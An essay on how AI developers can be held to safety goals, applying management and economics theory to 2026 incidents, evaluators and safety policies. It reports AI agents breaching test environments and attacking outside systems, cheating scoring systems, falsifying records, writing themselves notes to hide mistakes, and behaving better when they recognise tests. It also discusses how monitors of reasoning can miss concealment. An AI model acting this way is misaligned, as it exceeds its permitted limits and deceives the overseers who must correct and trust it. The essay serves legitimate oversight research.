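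Even good access has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that it considered often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They falsified entries in about 7 percent of their records. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious. It saw no agent successfully delete its records afterwards, but it could not rule out that some had.

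OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except in the places it marked. The report is still much better evidence than a company's unsupported assurance, but it shows that an incident can be seen in great detail and still leave some doubt about what happened.

### What an incident says about a catastrophe

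OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Incidents like these are much more informative than years without incidents. Those in the summer of 2026 showed that developers do not reliably keep their most capable models inside a test environment.

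Breaches reveal less about how close the world came to catastrophe. If there have been ten breaches and none caused a catastrophe, the same arithmetic as for the quiet years rules out only a catastrophe rate above about 26 percent per breach. At ten breaches a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a yearly risk of about 1 percent, while a rate of 1 in 10 would mean about 65 percent. Ten harmless breaches are compatible with both rates, although they are less likely under the second.

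People who understand the systems can narrow this range by asking what stopped each breach from going further. The developer was lucky if an agent stopped because it had finished its task, but if the agent ran into a barrier built to stop it, the barrier was at least part of the reason. This takes judgment, but it uses evidence that a simple count leaves out.

### Dangerous capabilities

A developer can test whether a model could attack a bank by giving it a similar task. If the model succeeds without cheating, that is strong evidence that it has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, better instructions or more time. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more time to reason than its public products allow, to find out the most they could do.

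Even a model's successes are hard to interpret if it cheats. METR summarizes a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 two-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60 percent if cheating counts as success, 40 percent if it counts as failure, and 50 percent if the evaluators discard those runs. Its time horizon would then be above, below or exactly two hours, respectively.

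The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had another weakness. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and its creators think some of those may be impossible. If a model solved only the other 700, nobody could be sure whether the rest were too hard for it or impossible.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since all the breaches in the table happened during training or evaluation. Developers switch off some safeguards when testing capability because the safeguards would hide what a model can do. Anthropic points out that these tests happen before anyone knows how capable the model is, so the people building the test environment have to guess how strong it needs to be.

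Despite these problems, a model's capabilities are much easier to observe than a catastrophe. Before anyone outside the company uses a model, testers can repeat a test on it, change the test and compare the model with others.

### A model's disposition to misbehave

A developer can run a model 3,000 times in a particular situation and, if it never misbehaves, conclude with 95 percent confidence that it would misbehave there less than about once in 1,000 times. No power plant can collect evidence that quickly. The main obstacle to measuring a model's disposition is that the result may apply only to the situation tested.

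The Hugging Face attack shows how much a model's behavior can depend on its situation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A tester who had used only solvable tasks might have seen very little of the behavior. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside their assigned task, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public products. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but if they are right, a test designed to show what a model can do may be a poor guide to what it normally does.

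Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut these actions from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. But the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

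Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it treats as real. Testers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of runs, while users will see it misbehave in 5 percent.

The models in Anthropic's incidents made the opposite mistake. They treated real companies as part of an exercise because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. One of the three models continued its attack even after recognizing that the target was real. Another considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped once it had good evidence that the target was real. Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but it warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and one incident per model is very little evidence. It also considers the incidents closer to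 an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. A reader could accept every fact in its report and still draw different conclusions about the models.

Even a thorough account of what a model did does not measure what it would do next. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not run new tests on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

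Developers can learn more by monitoring a model's written reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the test's scoring system. When OpenAI searched its older training records, it found that complex cheating had become more common during training. It could have known this earlier, but it improved its monitoring only in hindsight.

Such monitoring works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. Models write summaries to themselves so that they can continue long tasks, and sometimes these include instructions to hide a mistake. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6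 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for Astra. The lower rate is encouraging, but part of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's concealment. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the monitor would have to be about eight times less sensitive to concealment by Astra than by Sol.

### Where each outcome belongs in the grid

The four kinds of outcome are spread over three cells of the grid.

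| Safety outcome | Are results visible? | Is the work visible? | Closest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that have occurred | Yes, to a developer that searches its records | Mostly, where the precautions are well understood | Upper left |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the model succeeds honestly | Partly, since a better test might reveal more | Lower left |
| Disposition to misbehave | Only in situations that somebody has tested or monitored | No, since nobody knows which training is reliable | Lower right, near the left-hand column |
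| Catastrophes that have not happened | No | No | Lower right |

Incidents like Anthropic's belong in the upper left because experts know many of the right precautions. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet and whether anyone monitors it during tests. The Hugging Face attack is a weaker fit because its agents also used previously unknown weaknesses. Capability testing resembles Ouchi's boutique. Nobody can write down the best way to bring out everything a model can do, but a manager can see when a tester has found something others missed.

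Catastrophes fit better in the lower right than in the upper right until somebody knows which precautions are enough to prevent one. A manager can easily check whether staff followed the company's safety framework, but putting catastrophes in the upper right for that reason would make the developer like OSHA, whose managers knew that an inspector had followed the steps but not whether the steps prevented injuries.

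All of these placements describe what the developer can see. A regulator or a victim often cannot see the results of even an ordinary incident. The agency that runs Australia's Medicare portal, for example, did not learn of the June 19 breach until a staff member opened an email on September 11.

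## Which forms of control fit AI developers

An AI developer's safety work falls into several cells of the grid, so one form of control is unlikely to cover all of it. By late 2026, developers and governments were relying on written plans, capability thresholds, penalties, conscientious staff and outside evaluators. Applying the theories of Ouchi, Wilson and Holmström to these arrangements is an extrapolation, since they were not writing about AI companies. Most of the arrangements are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

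### Plans and paperwork

When experts know the right precaution, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, a developer or regulator can require it. Deciding what to require is harder when nobody knows which precautions are enough.

A regulator who wants safer factories can prescribe equipment, set a limit on harm, or make each company analyze its own hazards and write a plan for them. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that compulsory planning makes sense when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. Each company knows its own factory best, so the regulator makes it do the analysis and planning and checks that it has done so.

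AI developers seem to meet both conditions. Nobody can measure their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and their methods change so fast that a legislature that had prescribed particular safeguards in 2023 would have had to keep rewriting them. Some evidence also suggests that compulsory planning works. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in American states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals cut their releases more than factories in other states, though the effect wore off after about six years. But those factories had to report their releases, so a useless plan would eventually show up in the figures, whereas a useless plan for preventing an AI catastrophe might go unnoticed until the catastrophe happened.

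Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 as a stricter kind of rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, the first version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

A promise like this depends on somebody being able to tell when a model has reached the level. By February 2026, it was becoming difficult to tell this for models' ability to do AI research. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly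 more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models, and relies much less on binding promises. In a later revision, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Coglianese and Lazer's argument would predict the change in policy, since the company turned to planning and documents as its measurements got worse. Competition could also explain it, because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind.

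Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. A company should revise its rules as it learns, but Anthropic is writing the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Since April it has had to share some of that power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic but choose some of its directors. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

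Governments have turned parts of these frameworks into law. GovAI lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that build on them. Under the California law, a large developer must publish and follow a framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI says the risk assessments in it apply to models the company has released, and to models it uses internally only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. This scope may be too narrow, because the breaches of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models.

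A regulator can check that a plan exists much more easily than it can judge whether the plan is good. Safety cases, which OpenAI has started to use for training, can make plans easier to criticize. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A checklist records that staff took certain steps, but a safety case must also explain why those steps are enough, and critics can challenge that explanation.

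A safety case can still fail badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". An AI developer's staff could easily make the same assumption about a model they have worked with for months.

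Documents are more useful when a knowledgeable outsider reads them. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of the survey's size and wording. This is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also supports the policy, since the report was specific enough for METR to find the faults.

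An auditor who knows less will tend to find the lapses that matter least. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anyone with a calendar could have caught the delay. Only somebody who knows how to test models could have noticed the missing techniques, which were more likely to hide a dangerous capability. (Anthropic thought the risk from both was minimal.)

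### Thresholds, pauses and penalties

Developers can use output control only for results they can measure in time, which mostly means capabilities and incidents. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must take a step such as improving its security. Unlike a limit on accidents, it lets the developer act before anyone gets hurt.

It also has to be clear whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, so that one year would bring two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. In April 2026 the company had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. METR then studied the matter from inside the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

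*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A narrower estimate from benchmark scores was a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

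She may be right, but the figures can be read either way. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before, doubling it is more than the policy requires. But METR attributed only a majority of the speedup to AI. If AI caused 60 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the rate to only about 1.5. A critic and a company could accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether the company must act, and under a voluntary policy the company decides.

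Pausing after an incident avoids this problem, since everyone can agree that a breach has happened. But a pause helps only if people use it to find the cause. When OpenAI stopped testing for two days in early July, staff repaired the damage, but those in charge missed that the agents were communicating. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. A developer also loses ground to its competitors during a pause, so it has a reason to decide quickly that it has found the cause.

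A court can punish a developer that will not correct itself. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Liability suits harm of this size well because the victim and the cause are known and the developer can afford to pay.

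Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment proof problem: a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a safeguard would cut a developer's yearly chance of causing a pandemic that bad from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would prevent about $80 billion in expected harm a year. But a developer with assets of $1 trillion could pay at most $1 trillion in damages, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only about $5 billion a year.

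| | Calculation | Yearly value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| To the country | 0.005 × $16 trillion | $80 billion |
| To the developer | 0.005 × $1 trillion | $5 billion |

If the safeguard costs $10 billion a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the safeguard is worth eight times that to the country. If a court would trace the pandemic to the developer only half the time, the safeguard is worth $2.5 billion to the developer. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but an insurer would have no past claims to base its prices on and could also go bankrupt.

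Penalties can also discourage developers from searching for incidents the way Anthropic searched its old test runs. Suppose a developer pays a $10 million penalty for each incident it reports, and outsiders discover one in five of the incidents it hides. Hiding incidents then saves the developer money unless the penalty for a hidden incident that is discovered exceeds $50 million. Even with a penalty that large, a developer can avoid being punished for hiding incidents by never searching for them. A legislature that wants to punish incidents therefore also has to require developers to search their records, which is a rule about procedure.

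### What staff will refuse to do

Ouchi's theory suggests that a company should guard against catastrophes nobody can measure by relying on staff who want to prevent them. Engineers see shortcuts that never appear in a risk report, and so few people can train a leading AI model that a company would struggle to replace engineers who refused to do it.

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. The values they shared are harder to identify. They may have thought Altman was the best person to pursue the company's mission, but they were also loyal to colleagues, and many expected to profit from a planned sale of their shares. The clan opposed the board,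 which had the formal duty to protect the mission.

Shares give employees a common financial interest. An engineer with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if a six-month pause reduces the company's value by a tenth. Her own work hardly affects the share price, so the shares give her little reason to work harder, but they give her and thousands of colleagues the same reason to dislike a pause. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, fixed pay is better when employers cannot measure an important part of the job. By extension, a developer should probably not use its own shares to pay the people who decide whether a model is safe.

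Employees who disagree can resign. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic lost researchers who warned of existential threats, shortly before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

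A public resignation can give outsiders information they would not otherwise get, but it can also weaken opposition inside the organization. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organization's quality may be the first to leave, so fewer people remain to protest. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers would object to a dangerous shortcut. If 10 of them resign and the company replaces them with typical recruits, of whom one in five would object, only 12 objectors remain.

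Growth also changes who is in the group. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the working time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through new hires and partly through researchers moving over from other topics. If the original staff kept working the same hours, newcomers were doing about 44 percent of the work by September. The increase is probably good, since the company clearly needed more safety research. But the figure measures working time, not results, and many of the people doing the work had joined the group recently.

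Conscientious staff also need to be able to speak up. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, and in February 2026 it added a way for employees to inquire informally about possible violations of its safety framework. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and a company with valuable secrets does need rules to protect them. But Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. Staff who believe him will be more careful with evaluators, even if he is wrong about why he lost his job.

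### Outsiders inside the company

An economist would see outside evaluators of AI developers as a way to buy information. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as "embedded" evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

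Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a sensible reason for the arrangement. A developer cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. They can also follow decisions as they happen. Before this, outside evaluators mostly tested models that a developer had chosen to give them.

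By late November the companies had got this far:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff in place since October, with access much like that of the company's own risk assessors |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Narrow scope, and needs approval to publish |
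| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Access to versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December |
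| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR, an outside evaluator, has the best terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gives METR the access an employee would have, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

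OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on November 16. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results. Developers' unreleased models are often their most capable, so the public will not learn about some of the models that matter most.

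Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. At the Bristol hospital, the useful information came from an anesthetist whose superiors would probably not have put him on a list of approved employees.

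OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a reasonable middle position. He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to work with credible critics, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

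The evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, as it announced in August. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing costs and equipment.

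Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Their argument is supported by the case of Arthur Andersen, which was both auditor and consultant to Enron.

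Even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the developer chooses them. That choice matters a great deal to readers of their reports. Suppose a reader initially thinks a developer is as likely as not to have a serious safety problem, and an evaluator then reports finding none.

| Evaluator | Finds a real problem | Raises a false alarm | Reader's new estimate that the developer is safe |
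|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% of the time | 10% of the time | 82% |
| Lenient | 30% of the time | 5% of the time | 58% |

Readers learn very little from a lenient evaluator's favorable report, but the developer may prefer that evaluator because it finds fewer problems. Reputation limits this somewhat, since readers will eventually discount reports from evaluators who never find anything. An independent body could also choose the evaluator, as Anthropic's trust now partly does for Risk Reports.

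Redactions create a different difficulty. METR studied AI research at Anthropic under earlier terms, which let the company remove any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, much as the director of Ouchi's laboratory had to trust chemists' opinions of one another. Trusting METR on this is still better than trusting Anthropic, because METR would lose less if the answer were alarming.

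The companies had wanted more control than they got. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. One idea under discussion was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also remove one of the main benefits of using outsiders. For example, METR's staff can notice that one developer's precautions are unusually weak because METR has seen another's.

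### When AI agents do the research

Control by staff assumes that people do the work, but they are doing less of it. OpenAI estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its AI agents could complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI concludes that people are still central. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than famous benchmarks suggest. METR also heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

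If the trend continues, one part of the work will become easier to observe. A company can record every command an agent gives and much of its written reasoning, but it could never record a chemist's actions and thinking so fully. Such records allowed METR to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. But a complete log of an agent applying a training method doesn't help a manager who doesn't know whether the method is safe.

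Meanwhile, fewer people are in a position to object. Suppose a project involves a dangerous shortcut, and each person working on it independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). With three people and many agents, the chance that at least one of the people does is 27 percent. Agents could report shortcuts too, but copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may add little more than one. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to doubt that agents would provide this check.

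Developers control AI agents partly by methods like those they use on people. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This is output control with a very strong incentive, so Holmström and Milgrom would expect agents to neglect whatever the score leaves out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase because she knows her employer would not want it broken, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it.

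The economists' remedy for people was a weak bonus. This is hard to apply to AI agents, because they gain much of their ability from the scores used to train them. Developers also train models on written principles and examples of good conduct, which is closer to Ouchi's clan. Agents don't resign, and a company can double their number without diluting their values. But if a developer gets those values slightly wrong, every copy will have the same flaw, and the developer can't easily find out, because it can test a model's disposition only in particular situations.

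### Matching controls to outcomes

The table matches each kind of safety outcome with the control that seems to fit it best, given how much of the outcome people can observe.

| Safety outcome | Control that fits best | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that have occurred | Required precautions, with heavier penalties for hiding incidents than for having them | A duty to search records, and outsiders who repeat the search |
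| Dangerous capabilities | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | Testers who gain from finding more, and somebody other than the developer to decide disputes |
| Disposition to misbehave | Evaluators with access to training records and unreleased models | Freedom to talk to staff and publish evidence |
| Catastrophes that have not happened | Staff who care about preventing them, and written arguments that critics can attack | Somebody with the authority to stop the work |

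A bonus looks attractive only for finding dangerous capabilities. A developer could pay testers for each one they demonstrate, since an honest demonstration is easy to verify and hard to produce by luck. The developer would have to check that the model had not cheated, and keep the testers separate from the team that wants to release it. The same bonus for incidents might reward people for building test environments that leak.

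The case for embedded evaluators is strongest for assessing a model's disposition. Much of the evidence is already in training records, but outsiders cannot see it, and the developer's own staff may have become used to it. Evaluators with access to the records can examine many more situations than a test covers, including ones nobody designed as a test.

Every control in the table is weak against catastrophes, and combining them helps only if they fail for different reasons. A safety case, a conscientious engineer and an evaluator who trained in the same field may all miss the same danger, as the foresters did. If their conclusions differ, the developer has something to investigate, but somebody has to decide whether the work stops while it does. Transluce's published terms let it report to the public and take concerns to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but do not let it halt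 a training run.
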